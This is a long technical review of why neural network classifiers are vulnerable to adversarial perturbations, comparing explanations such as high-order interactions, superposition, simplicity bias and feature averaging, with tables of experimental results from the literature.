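In experiments with Gaussian noise, both papers found that the variance of real interactions grew exponentially with order. If τ was much larger than the noise, this growth is faster than the product formula predicts. The doubling rule could account for the difference.

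### Why random noise is a poor model of an attack

The worst-case column shows that a deliberate change also damages a high-order product more than a low-order one. But attackers don't need high-order products, because they can make many small effects add up that would cancel out under random noise.

Suppose a score is the sum of 10,000 inputs, each multiplied by a weight of +0.1 or −0.1, and each input can change by 0.01. Random changes typically shift the score by 0.1. An attacker who matches the direction of every change to the sign of its weight shifts the score by 10, even though the score has no interactions above order 1. Ren and colleagues mention a similar, older explanation from Goodfellow and colleagues, who attributed adversarial examples to networks behaving too much like linear functions.

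Liu and colleagues measured AND interactions under PGD attacks, which avoids the ambiguity of context order. They used six image classifiers and two small networks for census records and television news data. For each set of variables, they divided the interaction's average absolute change under attack by its average absolute strength on normal inputs. This ratio was usually higher for high-order interactions.

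This is more direct evidence than the pairwise results, but the averages include all sets of a given order, and most sets have effects close to zero. If an effect is pure noise, with independent random values before and after the attack, the ratio is about 1.4. The average ratio would therefore rise with order if a smaller share of sets were salient at high orders, even if salient interactions of all orders were equally robust. Repeating the measurement on salient interactions alone would show whether their robustness depends on order.

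The total change caused by adversarial perturbations, however, was largest at the middle orders in the experiment by Cheng and colleagues, as one would expect if the attack disturbed sets of all sizes.

Bayesian neural networks provide another test. They give each weight a probability distribution instead of a fixed value, and average their predictions over several random draws of the weights. Ren, Deng and colleagues found that randomness in the weights had almost the same effect as noise in the inputs and early layers of an ordinary network. Assuming that different interactions vary independently, they argued that a network learns an interaction less strongly if noise makes that interaction unstable. High-order interactions were indeed weaker in their Bayesian networks.

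These networks were also slightly more robust. Under a PGD attack, their accuracy was 77.51% on the census data and 53.54% on the television data, compared with 75.22% and 50.54% for ordinary networks with the same average weights. These gains are consistent with the theory, but averaging over random weights also smooths the output and makes it harder for the attacker to find the best direction. Either effect could improve robustness without involving high-order interactions.

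### Repairing images by dropping pixels

If attacks work through high-order interactions, removing those interactions should undo some of the damage. Ren and colleagues tested this by dropping random pixels from adversarial examples, and compared the results with cutout, which masks one large square. The table shows how many adversarial examples each method restored to the correct category, for networks with ordinary training.

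| Network | Cutout (25% of pixels) | 10% dropped | 20% dropped | 30% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 7.12% | 19.62% | 35.55% | 44.14% |
| ResNet-50 | 10.63% | 28.53% | 45.53% | 52.33% |
| DenseNet-161 | 11.32% | 27.16% | 46.15% | 56.35% |

Dropping pixels clearly worked better, but the method did more than remove interactions. Ren and colleagues filled each dropped pixel with the average of its neighbors, which blurs away part of the perturbation. They also stopped the attack as soon as it succeeded, so the adversarial examples had barely crossed the boundary between categories, and a small disturbance may have been enough to push many of them back.

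Their theory doesn't explain why dropping pixels at random repairs about five times as many images as cutout. They prove that when a share α of the variables is missing, all interactions above a context order of roughly (1 − α)n disappear. This depends only on how many variables are missing, so masking a 25% square removes about the same range of context orders as dropping 25% of the pixels at random. Smoothing explains the difference, as does the fact that a large square can cover the object while leaving the rest of the perturbation intact.

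The two experiments also use different variables. Ren and colleagues measured interactions among 256 patches of 196 pixels each. Dropping 30% of the pixels at random removes part of every patch but never masks a whole one, so it doesn't remove interactions among patches as they measured them. A better test would mask whole patches with the usual baseline values and compare the result with that of a light blur that masks nothing.

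### Predictive but fragile features

Other explanations of adversarial examples make predictions that don't follow from interaction order alone. In 2019, Ilyas and colleagues proposed that networks rely on "non-robust features", which are useful for recognizing objects but easy to change with a small perturbation. For example, a faint texture that people don't notice might be a reliable sign of a cat in normal photographs.

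*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) summarizes an experiment in which researchers perturbed each training image toward a wrong category and labeled it with that category. A new network trained on these images classified normal images correctly, so the perturbations must have contained information that holds for real objects.

This result is hard to reconcile with the claim that high-order interactions are memorized and that attacks work through them. If attacks worked only by disturbing memorized accidental patterns, the new network would have learned nothing useful about normal images. Either attacks also use features that generalize, or many of the high-order interactions they use are not memorized. The second possibility would fit the finding that about a third of sixth-order effects recurred in a network trained on different images.

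A feature of any order can be fragile in this sense. In the example with 10,000 inputs, each input could be a genuine but weak clue, and the attacker would still succeed by changing them all slightly. Some networks are vulnerable because they rely on such simple features.

### High frequencies

Several earlier studies link adversarial perturbations to high-frequency detail, meaning rapid changes in brightness from one pixel to the next. If this link explains the attacks, blurring an attacked image should undo the attack, and networks that ignore fine detail should be more robust. Neither prediction depends on how many image patches interact.

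Ren and colleagues compared the two accounts by checking how well each measure separated normal images from adversarial ones. Interactions did better than frequencies, but the comparison was uneven. The researchers calculated the interactions from the probability of the correct category, which the attack was designed to lower, whereas the frequency measure used only the image. Even the network's output on the unmasked image should separate the two groups well.

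### Superposition

A third account concerns how a network represents features internally. Many researchers think it represents a feature, such as "has fur", as a direction in the space of its neurons' activations. A layer with 512 neurons can have at most 512 directions at right angles to one another. To represent more features than that, it has to let some directions overlap, which is called superposition. Activating one feature then slightly activates others.

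This interference is usually harmless because few features are active at once, but an attacker can activate many of them together. If 100 features each overlap with a target feature by 0.1, raising one of them by 0.05 raises the target's reading by only 0.005, but raising all 100 by that amount raises it by 0.5.

In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage and colleagues suggested a connection between superposition and adversarial examples. In small networks, vulnerability rose with the number of features per dimension, but they were "hesitant to speculate" about how much superposition matters in practice. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Arora and colleagues, 2026) reports that vulnerability more than triples as superposition forms.

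Gorton and Lewis tested the link between superposition and vulnerability in both directions, using small networks that had to compress 100 features into 20 neurons and then reconstruct them. Making the features rarer increased superposition, and it also increased vulnerability, apart from one dip. Adversarial training reduced superposition. It seemed to do the same in ResNet-18, though there they could only estimate superposition from how well a second network, a sparse autoencoder, could split the activations into separate features. In the last stage of ResNet-18, images attacked with PGD activated 2.8 times as many of these features as normal images did. Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that they couldn't vary superposition directly in a real network, so they don't know how much of its vulnerability superposition causes.

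Superposition can also be used to predict the direction of an attack. In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) trained small linear networks that had to represent more classes than they had dimensions. The networks' task was to identify which class had the most evidence in the input. The researchers derived the best perturbation from the overlaps between classes. PGD found nearly the same one, with a cosine similarity between 0.92 and 0.97, where 1 means the same direction and random perturbations score 0.

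In a linear network, however, the formula gives the best attack direction whether or not there is superposition. Arora and colleagues also warn that an attack formula alone does not establish superposition as the source of vulnerability. The transfer results are more informative. Attacks made for one network fooled another 5% of the time when their features were arranged differently and 98% when they were arranged alike. Stevinson and colleagues also found the predicted structure in attacks on vision transformers, a newer type of image classifier. They conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability but not necessary.

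Adversarial attacks can succeed without high-order interactions. In their small networks, each class score is a weighted sum of the inputs, so every interaction has order 1 if the baseline value is zero. PGD still reliably finds adversarial examples for these networks.

Superposition might produce the pattern that Ren and colleagues found. Networks often suppress weak interference by keeping a feature off until its input passes a threshold. For example, an attacker might perturb ten patches that each add 0.1 to a wrong feature's input, and the feature might turn on above 0.85. Its output would then be 0.15 with all ten patches visible, 0.05 with nine, and 0 with eight or fewer.

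| AND interactions the attack creates | Effect |
|---|---|
| Orders 1 to 8 | 0 |
| Order 9 (ten sets) | +0.05 each |
| Order 10 | −0.35 |

The perturbation works by simple addition, but masking detects only interactions of orders 9 and 10 because the feature turns on only when almost all the patches are visible. In such a case, the attack creates the high-order interactions. The normal image need not contain any that the attacker could exploit, so measuring it beforehand would not reveal the weakness.

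## Does training toward low order improve generalization or robustness?

Networks trained to avoid high context orders have a smaller gap between training and test loss, and the small networks among them are slightly more robust to adversarial attacks. But networks trained this way are not consistently more accurate. On some tasks, networks generalize better when training counters their bias toward low degree.

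Most of the evidence so far is correlational. Networks that memorize or overfit also have more high-order interactions, but these might be only a by-product, and suppressing them could then leave the memorization in place in some other form. Researchers can test this by directly changing the order of a network's interactions while keeping its architecture and training data the same. The test is convincing only if the training method changes little besides interaction order.

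### Losses that favor some orders

Deng and colleagues add a term to the training loss that compares the network's output on a larger and a smaller set of visible variables:

$$\Delta u(r_1,r_2)=\underset{S_1\subset S_2}{\text{average}}\Big(v(S_2)-\frac{r_2}{r_1}\,v(S_1)\Big)$$

where S₁ contains a fraction r₁ of the variables and S₂ a fraction r₂. The factor r₂/r₁ cancels the effects that single variables have on their own. If ten patches each add 1 to a score, the score is 10 with all of them visible and 7 with seven visible, and 10 − (10/7) × 7 = 0. If the score of 10 comes from one interaction among all ten patches, it is 0 with seven visible, so the difference is 10.

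Deng and colleagues calculate this difference for every category. Their encouraging loss trains the network to classify correctly from these differences alone. Their suppressing loss trains it to be as unsure as possible when given only these differences.

The "low-order" networks were trained with the suppressing loss on context orders from 0.7n upward. The "high-order" networks were trained with it on context orders up to 0.5n, and the suppressed signal in their case is the output with half the variables visible minus the output with none. The table shows how much of an AND interaction's effect enters each suppressed signal when there are ten variables.

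| AND order | Signal suppressed in low-order networks | Signal suppressed in high-order networks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| 3 | 0.58 | 0.08 |
| 4 | 0.76 | 0.02 |
| 6 | 0.95 | 0 |
| 10 | 1 | 0 |

The low-order penalty also applies to pairs, but much less strongly than to large sets. The measured joint effects changed mostly within the intended ranges. Training took about three times as long as usual.

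However, a network can reduce these losses in ways that have little to do with order. It can do so by becoming less confident, because halving all its scores also halves the differences. It can also learn to detect masking and give uncertain predictions whenever half the image is blank, while treating complete images as before. Researchers measure order with the same kind of masking, so they would record a change in order even if the network's behavior on complete images stayed the same.

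The low-order penalty also favors networks that spread their evidence evenly. Training uses randomly drawn subsets, according to Deng et al. (2021). If a single patch supplies the entire score of 10, the difference is 10 when that patch is masked and −4.3 when it is visible. The penalty applies in both cases, even though the patch's effect has order 1.

### Smaller loss gaps, similar accuracy

The results for image classifiers all show the same trend. Each cell in the next table gives the training loss, followed by the gap between test and training loss.

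| Network and data | Low-order | Normal | High-order |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.093 / 0.384 | 0.004 / 0.580 | 0.004 / 0.761 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 0.059 / 0.396 | 0.002 / 0.507 | 0.002 / 0.614 |
| AlexNet, Tiny-ImageNet | 0.188 / 1.66 | 0.016 / 2.76 | 0.027 / 2.88 |
| VGG-16, Tiny-ImageNet | 0.226 / 1.75 | 0.006 / 2.98 | 0.011 / 3.35 |

Part of the smaller gap comes from underfitting, since the low-order networks fit their training data less well. But underfitting doesn't explain all of it, because their test loss was also lower. For AlexNet on CIFAR-10, adding the training loss and the gap gives a test loss of 0.48 for the low-order network, 0.58 for the normal one and 0.77 for the high-order one.

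Accuracy did not follow the same pattern. The 2021 paper reports each kind of network's test accuracy on 50 of Tiny-ImageNet's 200 categories.

| Network and data | Low-order | Normal | High-order |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | 86.97 | 88.52 | 88.68 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 89.99 | 90.50 | 90.84 |
| VGG-19, CIFAR-10 | 89.74 | 90.61 | 90.79 |
| AlexNet, Tiny-ImageNet | 58.68 | 56.00 | 56.12 |
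| VGG-16, Tiny-ImageNet | 55.60 | 56.16 | 55.36 |
| VGG-19, Tiny-ImageNet | 55.04 | 52.56 | 53.28 |

On CIFAR-10, the high-order networks were the most accurate, and the low-order networks were less accurate than normally trained ones. On Tiny-ImageNet, two of the three low-order networks were about 2.5 percentage points more accurate than with normal training.

Test loss can fall without a gain in accuracy if a network becomes less confident. For example, suppose two networks choose between two categories, and each classifies all its training images and 90% of its test images correctly. One is always 99.9% confident and the other is always 95% confident. The more confident network has a training loss of 0.001 and a gap between test and training loss of 0.69, because each confident mistake adds a large loss. The less confident one has a training loss of 0.051 and a gap of 0.29. These two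 networks are equally accurate, but their losses differ in much the same way as those of the high-order and low-order AlexNets on CIFAR-10.

Lower confidence is therefore a plausible explanation for much of the smaller gap. It would not explain the higher accuracy on Tiny-ImageNet, where the low-order penalty may have helped. Comparing the low-order networks with normal networks whose confidence had been lowered to match would separate the two effects.

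Deng and colleagues also tested whether high-order networks rely more on the overall structure of an object. They masked either random patches or only the patches around the edge, leaving the center intact. High-order networks did much better with the edges masked than with random masking, while low-order networks did about equally well in both conditions or even better with random masking. But Deng and colleagues had trained the high-order networks to give uncertain predictions when random patches were missing, so these networks would do badly with random masking even if they didn't rely more on structure.

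### Accuracy under attack

Deng and colleagues tested robustness only on small networks for tabular data, with 12 input variables for the Census data and 10 for the Commercial data (features of television news). The table shows accuracy under a PGD attack. The "middle-order" networks were trained with a loss that encouraged interactions with context orders from 0.3n to 0.7n.

| Network and data | Low-order | Normal | Middle-order | High-order |
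|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP-5, Census | 42.40 | 38.22 | 15.93 | 7.31 |
| MLP-8, Census | 44.65 | 39.33 | 18.10 | 2.02 |
| MLP-5, Commercial | 29.76 | 27.01 | 23.70 | 22.00 |
| MLP-8, Commercial | 28.86 | 25.92 | 22.55 | 20.58 |

The ranking of the results is the same in every row, but the effects differ in size. Training toward low order raised accuracy by 3 to 5 points, while training toward high order lowered it by 5 points on the Commercial data and by more than 30 on the Census data. Even the best network was not robust in any practical sense, since a program that always chose the more common of the two categories would get at least 50% right under any attack.

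Deng and colleagues conclude in 2025 that vulnerability comes mainly from high-order interactions, in agreement with the ImageNet experiment by Ren and colleagues. However, their training method offers a more direct explanation. The 2025 paper describes a suppressing loss as the only extra loss for low-order networks, but its attack results are identical to those in the 2021 paper, whose appendix gives a different recipe. In that recipe, the low-order networks also had an encouraging loss for context orders from 0 to 0.5n, and both extra losses had ten times the weight of the classification loss.

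The encouraging loss trains a network to classify correctly when half of its input variables are set to their average values. An attacker can also shift variables toward their averages, so the low-order network has already been trained on a similar change. The high-order network was trained to give uncertain outputs on such inputs, so shifting variables this way is an easy attack against it. The results support training on partly masked inputs as a mild defense, but they don't show that the number of variables in an interaction makes it vulnerable.

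The 2021 paper itself cautions that order does not fully determine robustness, because adversarial training also makes a network's interactions more robust.

### Dropout

Dropout is a much more common way to weaken high-order interactions. If it hides each input variable with probability p at each training step, an AND interaction of order k stays intact with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, because all k variables must remain.

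| Order | Survival with p = 0.2 | Survival with p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 50% |
| 2 | 64% | 25% |
| 5 | 33% | 3% |
| 10 | 11% | 0.1% |

Dropout with rate p usually scales the remaining inputs by 1/(1 − p) to keep their average unchanged. A product of k inputs then also keeps its average, but it becomes noisier as k grows. If a model fits this product by minimizing squared error, the noise shrinks the best coefficient to (1 − p)ᵏ times the true one. With p = 0.2, the model learns a product of two inputs at 64% of its true strength and a product of ten at 11%.

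Lengerich and colleagues see dropout as offsetting the growth in the number of possible interactions as order increases. Among 25 variables, there are about 10,900 times as many sets of ten as pairs. At a dropout rate of 0.5, a set of ten stays intact 256 times less often than a pair, so the ratio among intact sets falls to about 43. Dropout at that rate therefore offsets most, but not all, of the growth.

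The formula applies directly only to dropout on the inputs. Engineers also use dropout on hidden units. A hidden unit that already combines ten inputs is kept with probability 1 − p, the same as any other unit.

*Interpreting and Boosting Dropout from a Game-Theoretic View* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2021) makes a similar argument with the pairwise measure. As restated in *Understanding Data Augmentation from a Robustness Perspective* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), dropout leaves fewer other variables visible alongside a pair, so fewer interactions contribute to the pair's joint effect. With eight other variables visible, up to 256 interactions contribute, but if four of the eight drop out, at most 16 do.

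However, Liu and colleagues report that in the experiments, dropout weakened joint effects more at low context orders than at middle and high ones. Context order is different from order, which makes this result less surprising. At low context orders, researchers measure how a network responds when almost all of the input is masked, and dropout may make that response steadier by exposing the network to incomplete inputs.

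### Data augmentation

Liu and colleagues found the same shift with data augmentation, or training on altered copies of images. They compared a normally trained Wide ResNet with versions trained using six augmentation methods, including Cutout, which removes part of an image, and Mixup, which blends two images. All six improved robustness, reduced the share of joint effects at low context orders, and increased the share at middle and high orders. PixMix, which blends intricate patterns into images, had the best overall balance of robustness measures, the smallest low-order share and the largest high-order share.

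Liu and colleagues infer that middle and high context orders contribute more to robustness than low ones. In their conclusion, they also describe a shift from both low and high orders toward the middle, which doesn't match the rise they report in the high-order share.

The inference is weak because these shares, like the charts of the two training phases, show only relative strength. The middle and high shares would grow even if augmentation did nothing except weaken joint effects at low context orders.

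Liu and colleagues also propose predicting robustness from a score based on the ratio of middle-order to low-order interaction strength. On CIFAR-10, the score had a correlation above 0.9 with most measures of robustness, including accuracy under PGD attacks. But they chose the score's three cutoffs to maximize its average correlation with those same measures. With only six augmentation methods and a baseline to fit, a high correlation is not surprising, and the score would need testing on new models.

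The augmented networks and the high-order networks of Deng and colleagues both had relatively weak joint effects at low context orders, but augmentation increased robustness while the high-order losses reduced it. We therefore can't judge whether a network is robust from its distribution of context orders alone. One difference between the two methods is that augmentation trained networks to give correct answers on altered inputs, whereas the high-order loss trained them to give uncertain ones.

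### Countering the low-degree bias

Low-order bias can also cause overfitting. Gorji, Amrollahi and Krause (2023), in *A Scalable Walsh-Hadamard Regularizer to Overcome the Low-degree Spectral Bias*, trained a five-layer network on a function of ten binary variables, the sum of five equally strong parities, one of each degree from 1 to 5. The training set contained 200 of the 1,024 possible inputs.

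The network learned the low-degree parities but not the high-degree ones, and it also learned false parities of low degree. At degrees 2 and 3, its error first fell and then rose again while the total strength of its parities kept growing, the usual sign of overfitting. There are 386 parities of degree 4 or less, counting the constant, so a network can fit 200 examples without finding the correct parity of degree 5.

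This directly contradicts the idea that overfitting must be high-order. The false patterns at degrees 2 and 3 are low-order as AND interactions too.

Gorji and colleagues address the problem by adding the sum of the absolute values of the network's Fourier coefficients to the training loss, which favors functions with few parities, whatever their degree. *Epistatic Net* (Aghazadeh and colleagues, 2021) had already used this penalty, but calculating it exactly for n variables requires the network's output on all 2ⁿ inputs, which is impractical when n exceeds about 20.

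Their cheaper version works as follows:

1. At each training step, a random rule selects 2ᵇ inputs, where b is much smaller than n.
2. The Fourier expansion of the outputs on these inputs has 2ᵇ coefficients. Each is the sum of a group of the network's original coefficients.
3. The penalty is the sum of the absolute values of these group totals.
4. The next step uses a new random rule, which regroups the coefficients.

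The regrouping matters because two important coefficients in one group can cancel or interfere with each other. If a function has 25 important parities, the chance that a given parity shares its group with another important one is at most 19% for b = 7 and 0.3% for b = 13. With 100 variables, the version with b = 13 needs 8,192 outputs per step instead of 2¹⁰⁰.

The penalty helped the ten-variable network learn the high-degree parities and avoid the false low-degree ones. It also improved predictions for functions of 25, 50 and 100 variables at every training-set size tested. On three sets of protein measurements and one of processor running times, it beat normal training and several other methods in nearly all comparisons. These tests used small training sets, where the risk of learning false patterns is especially high. *Spectral Regularization Allows Data-frugal Learning over Combinatorial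 Spaces* (2022) also presents favoring few parities as a way to correct networks' bias toward many low-frequency ones.

In another test, Gorji and colleagues fitted a random forest, a model made of many decision trees, to two of the datasets and wrote it as a sum of parities. Deleting the weakest parities first preserved accuracy on new data better than deleting those of highest degree first. This is almost guaranteed for one of the protein datasets because it contains all 8,192 combinations of 13 mutations, and when every combination counts equally, the error from deleting a parity is the square of its coefficient. The result for processor running times is more informative because that dataset does not weight all binary inputs equally.

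### When lowering order helps

Whether training toward low order helps depends on how much real information the high orders contain and how much noise they add. For example, a function of ten binary variables might be measured once at each of its 1,024 inputs, with a noise variance of 1. A model that fits every measurement exactly also fits the noise, which adds an error variance of 1/1,024 to each parity coefficient. The total error at each degree is then proportional to the number of parities of that degree.

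| Degree | Number of parities | Error from fitting the noise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.010 |
| 2 | 45 | 0.044 |
| 3 | 120 | 0.117 |
| 5 | 252 | 0.246 |
| 8 | 45 | 0.044 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.001 |

Suppose the true function contains one parity of degree 5, with a coefficient of 0.4. Leaving out all parities of degree 5 removes a noise error of 0.246 but adds an error of 0.4² = 0.16 from the missing true parity, so predictions improve. With four measurements per input, the noise error falls to about 0.06, and leaving out these parities makes predictions worse. Keeping only the correct degree-5 parity is best in both cases, so a penalty on the number of parities can outperform a bias toward low degree.

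This may explain why the low-order losses did better on Tiny-ImageNet than on CIFAR-10. Tiny-ImageNet has 500 training images per category and CIFAR-10 has 5,000, so a network trained on Tiny-ImageNet has less evidence for telling real patterns from accidental ones. Photographs are also well suited to low-order training. Pruning experiments by Li and colleagues indicate that image classifiers rely mostly on interactions of orders 1 to 3, so suppressing higher orders does little harm to their performance.

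In the opposite case, the answer depends on particular combinations of inputs, as in a password check or a protein in which several mutations matter only together. A low-order penalty then removes the pattern the network needs to learn. Testing can detect this if the test data contain enough of the relevant combinations. In the newsgroup experiment by Lengerich and colleagues, for example, the best dropout rate fell as the planted interaction grew from one variable to three.

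## Can networks that rely on simple features be fragile too?

A network that relies on one simple cue can be very fragile, because changing that cue changes its answer. When experiments gave networks several predictive features, the networks used the simplest one and ignored others that would have made them more robust. Researchers have proved that training some small networks leads to solutions that generalize well but are easy to attack, even though robust solutions exist. High-order interactions may still be unstable, but using only low-order ones doesn't guarantee robustness.

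### The simplest feature wins

Simplicity bias is the tendency of neural networks to learn to use simple features, even when more complex ones are also predictive. Researchers had mostly considered it an advantage, since simple patterns often hold for new data. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) argued that it could also explain why networks are easy to fool. One of their examples is telling white swans from bears. Color alone gives the right answer for almost every picture, but it fails for polar bears. Shape is more reliable but requires a more complicated rule.

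They defined a feature's simplicity by how many cuts it takes to separate the two categories. For a linear feature, positive examples have values from 0.1 to 1 and negative examples from −1 to −0.1, so one cut is enough. For a "5-slab" feature, positive and negative examples alternate over five ranges of values, so separating them takes four cuts.

Their main dataset had one linear feature and 49 complex (5-slab) features, each of which was enough to predict the category perfectly. To find out which features a trained network used, they shuffled a feature's values among the examples so that it no longer matched the category. Shuffling the linear feature reduced the networks to guessing, while shuffling all 49 complex features at once didn't affect accuracy. The result was the same with 249 complex features. The networks could learn the complex features, since they reached 100% accuracy with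 them when the linear one was missing.

Shah and colleagues repeated the test with pictures of a handwritten digit above a photograph. A 0 always appeared with a car and a 1 with a truck. Four standard image classifiers relied entirely on the digit, although one of them, GoogLeNet, could distinguish the cars from the trucks with 95.4% accuracy given only the photographs. A network like this would call a car a truck if the digit above it were a 1, with its usual confidence.

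It is also easy to attack. For DenseNet-121, the researchers found a single small perturbation that worked on many images, and 99.3% of it fell on the digit. A network that took a vote among 50 equally good features would be harder to fool, because an attacker would have to change about 25 of them. If each change is the same size, the perturbation must be √25 = 5 times as long as one that changes a single feature.

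Simplicity bias can also hurt accuracy on ordinary test data. In another dataset, Shah and colleagues made the linear feature noisy, so that it predicted the label correctly only 95% of the time, and added 7-slab features that were always correct. The networks still used only the linear feature and got 94% to 95% of test examples right. Their training accuracy was 98% to almost 100%, above the 95% possible with the linear feature alone, so they must have memorized most of the training examples that the linear feature got wrong instead of learning the slab features.

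Two common remedies didn't solve the problem. Ensembles, which average the predictions of several networks, still used none of the complex features. Adversarial training made the networks somewhat more robust by getting them to combine several simple features, but they still didn't use the complex ones.

Shah and colleagues used a different notion of simplicity and did not measure interaction order. By their measure a 5-slab feature is complex, even though it is a function of one variable. However, they rotated the synthetic data, which turned each feature into a weighted sum of all 50 inputs. After rotation, a score that rises linearly with the linear feature still has order 1, because it only adds up the effects of single inputs. A rule based on a 5-slab feature has to go up and down as the weighted sum grows, which creates high-order interactions. So if the networks' scores were roughly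 linear, the networks had learned a low-order solution, and the more robust alternative was of higher order.

### What later studies added

The 2020 experiments used artificial data, and Shah and colleagues only conjectured that the results hold more widely. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (2023), by Morwani, Batra and colleagues, replaced the hand-picked features with a general definition of simplicity bias and established the bias for networks with one hidden layer. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) reports that the bias can do harm even when the data are balanced and contain no obvious shortcut, because one group of examples may be more complex for a model than another.

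Evidence from larger models is mixed. Chang, Wang and Sun (2025), in *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, studied CLIP, a family of models that match images with text. They strengthened simplicity bias in some models by making the activation functions smoother. They measured the bias by comparing how sensitive the output was to coarse and to fine detail. In one model, the ratio of the two sensitivities rose from 1.59 to 2.42.

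After fine-tuning, models with a weaker bias were more robust to PGD and similar attacks, as the 2020 paper would suggest. But models with a stronger bias did better on images from unfamiliar settings, the opposite of the result with the stacked digits and photographs. A preference for coarse detail helps when the fine detail changes between settings, and hurts when the coarse detail is misleading.

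The result for attacks has another possible explanation. PGD follows the network's gradients, and smoother activation functions may give it better gradients to follow. Chang and colleagues also found that models with a stronger bias were more robust to attacks prepared on other models, which would fit this explanation because these attacks don't use the target's gradients.

### Robust solutions that training misses

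*The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) studies the problem mathematically in a setting where a robust network certainly exists. The data form k clusters in d dimensions, and each cluster belongs to one of two categories. The cluster centers have length √d and point in nearly perpendicular directions. The network has two layers and uses ReLU units, whose output is 0 until their input passes a threshold and then rises linearly.

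They proved three things about this setting:

1. If training reaches a low enough loss, the network approaches a solution that classifies new examples correctly. This holds however many units the network has, as long as the training set covers all the clusters.
2. A perturbation of length about √(d/k) is enough to change the network's answer when both categories contain a fair share of the clusters. The same perturbation, with its sign reversed for one category, works on nearly every example and on every network that training could approach.
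3. Another network of the same kind also classifies the data correctly, but changing its answer takes a perturbation longer than √d/8.

The trained network is thus fragile without overfitting. The robust network has one unit for each cluster, and that unit stays off for inputs from other clusters, so a small change to an input affects only one unit. The trained network instead responds to changes in the directions of all k clusters at once.

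For example, suppose there are 16 inputs and 16 clusters, and each cluster's center has the value 10 in its own input and 0 in the rest. Eight clusters belong to category A and eight to category B.

An averaging classifier adds up the eight A inputs and subtracts the eight B inputs. At the center of an A cluster, the score is 10. An attacker can lower every A input by 0.625 and raise every B input by 0.625, which reduces the score by 16 × 0.625 = 10, to the boundary between the categories. This perturbation has length √16 × 0.625 = 2.5.

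The second classifier has a detector for each cluster, which responds only when its input exceeds 5. Small changes to the other 15 inputs now have no effect. The attacker has to lower the cluster's own input from 10 to 5 and raise one B input from 0 to 5, a perturbation of length √(5² + 5²) ≈ 7.1. That point is halfway between the two cluster centers, so no classifier could keep both centers farther from its boundary.

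The averaging classifier gets worse as the number of clusters grows:

| Clusters | Distance to the boundary, averaging | Distance to the boundary, one detector per cluster |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.1 | 7.1 |
| 4 | 5.0 | 7.1 |
| 16 | 2.5 | 7.1 |
| 100 | 1.0 | 7.1 |

Interaction order does not show which classifier is fragile. If masking sets an input to 0, both classifiers have order 1, because each adds up functions of single inputs. If each cluster instead has ten inputs with the value 1, rather than one input with the value 10, the averaging classifier still has order 1. But a detector that turns on when the sum of its ten inputs exceeds 5 needs at least six of them, so all its interactions have orders 6 to 10. Its boundary is still 2.8 times as far away as the averaging classifier's, so the low-order classifier is the fragile one here.

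Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) proved in *Feature Averaging* that gradient descent, the standard training method, does produce averaging networks on data of this kind. After a limited number of steps, each unit's weights are roughly proportional to the average of the cluster centers in its category. This confirmed a conjecture by Min and Vidal in a slightly different setting.

They also proved that more detailed labels can prevent the problem. When each training example is labeled with its cluster instead of only its category, each unit learns a single cluster, and the network becomes about as robust as possible. This outcome depends on which solution gradient descent reaches, because a fragile network could also identify every cluster correctly.

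To test this on real images, Li, Pan and colleagues merged the ten categories of CIFAR-10 into two groups of five. They trained one ResNet-18 to distinguish the two groups and another to distinguish all ten categories, and combined the second network's scores into the same two groups. The network trained on ten labels was more accurate under PGD attacks. The result was the same on MNIST, with odd and even digits as the two groups. The images were identical in each comparison, so the difference came from the labels. But ten labels also give a network more information about each image, which might make it more robust even if it never averaged its features.

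The proofs cover only small networks and idealized data. Li, Pan and colleagues assume exactly perpendicular clusters and a number of dimensions that grows at least as fast as k¹⁰, and they train only the first layer. The theory shows that training can miss a robust solution, but it doesn't show how much of a large image classifier's fragility comes from averaging.

### Dense associative memories

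Research on associative memories, which are networks that store patterns and restore damaged copies of them, also links robustness to "higher-order interactions", but uses the term differently. John Hopfield described the classical associative memory in 1982. In a simulation from Dehghani's *Memory as an Energy Landscape* (2026), a network of 400 units that stored 18 patterns recovered one of them from a copy with 28% of its values flipped.

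The network does this by changing one unit at a time to reduce a quantity called the energy. In a dense associative memory, the energy is

$$E(x) = -\frac{1}{N^{n-1}}\sum_{\mu}\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{N}\xi_i^{\mu}x_i\Big)^{n}$$

where N is the number of units, xᵢ is the state of unit i (+1 or −1), and ξ^μ is a stored pattern. The inner sum measures how well the current state matches that pattern. The classical network has n = 2.

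In this literature, "order" means the power n, because multiplying out the power gives products of up to n units. It does not mean the number of input variables in a salient interaction. The classifiers described below count any negative match as zero, and whether a match is negative depends on all the pixels together, so even a network with n = 2 can have interactions among many pixels.

Raising n gives the best match more weight. Suppose an image has a match of 10 with a stored pattern for the correct digit, and an attacker gives it a match of 3 with each of twenty patterns for a wrong digit. With n = 2, the wrong digit wins, with a score of 180 (20 × 3²) against 100 (10²). With n = 30, the correct digit wins by a factor of more than 100 trillion. A low power lets many weak matches outweigh a strong one, much as in the averaging classifier, while a high power makes the network behave more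 like a set of separate detectors.

Krotov and Hopfield (2017), in *Dense Associative Memory is Robust to Adversarial Inputs*, trained such networks with powers of 2, 3, 20 and 30 to classify MNIST digits. The networks' error rates on normal test images were all between 1.4% and 1.8%. Most of the learned patterns were features useful for several digits when the power was low, but prototypes that resembled one whole digit when it was high.

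They then changed each test image just enough for a network to misclassify it. The network with n = 30 correctly classified 97% of the images that fooled the networks with n = 2 and n = 3. It still failed on images made to fool it, but to a person these looked like a blend of two digits, while those that fooled the other two networks looked like the original digit with a little speckled noise.

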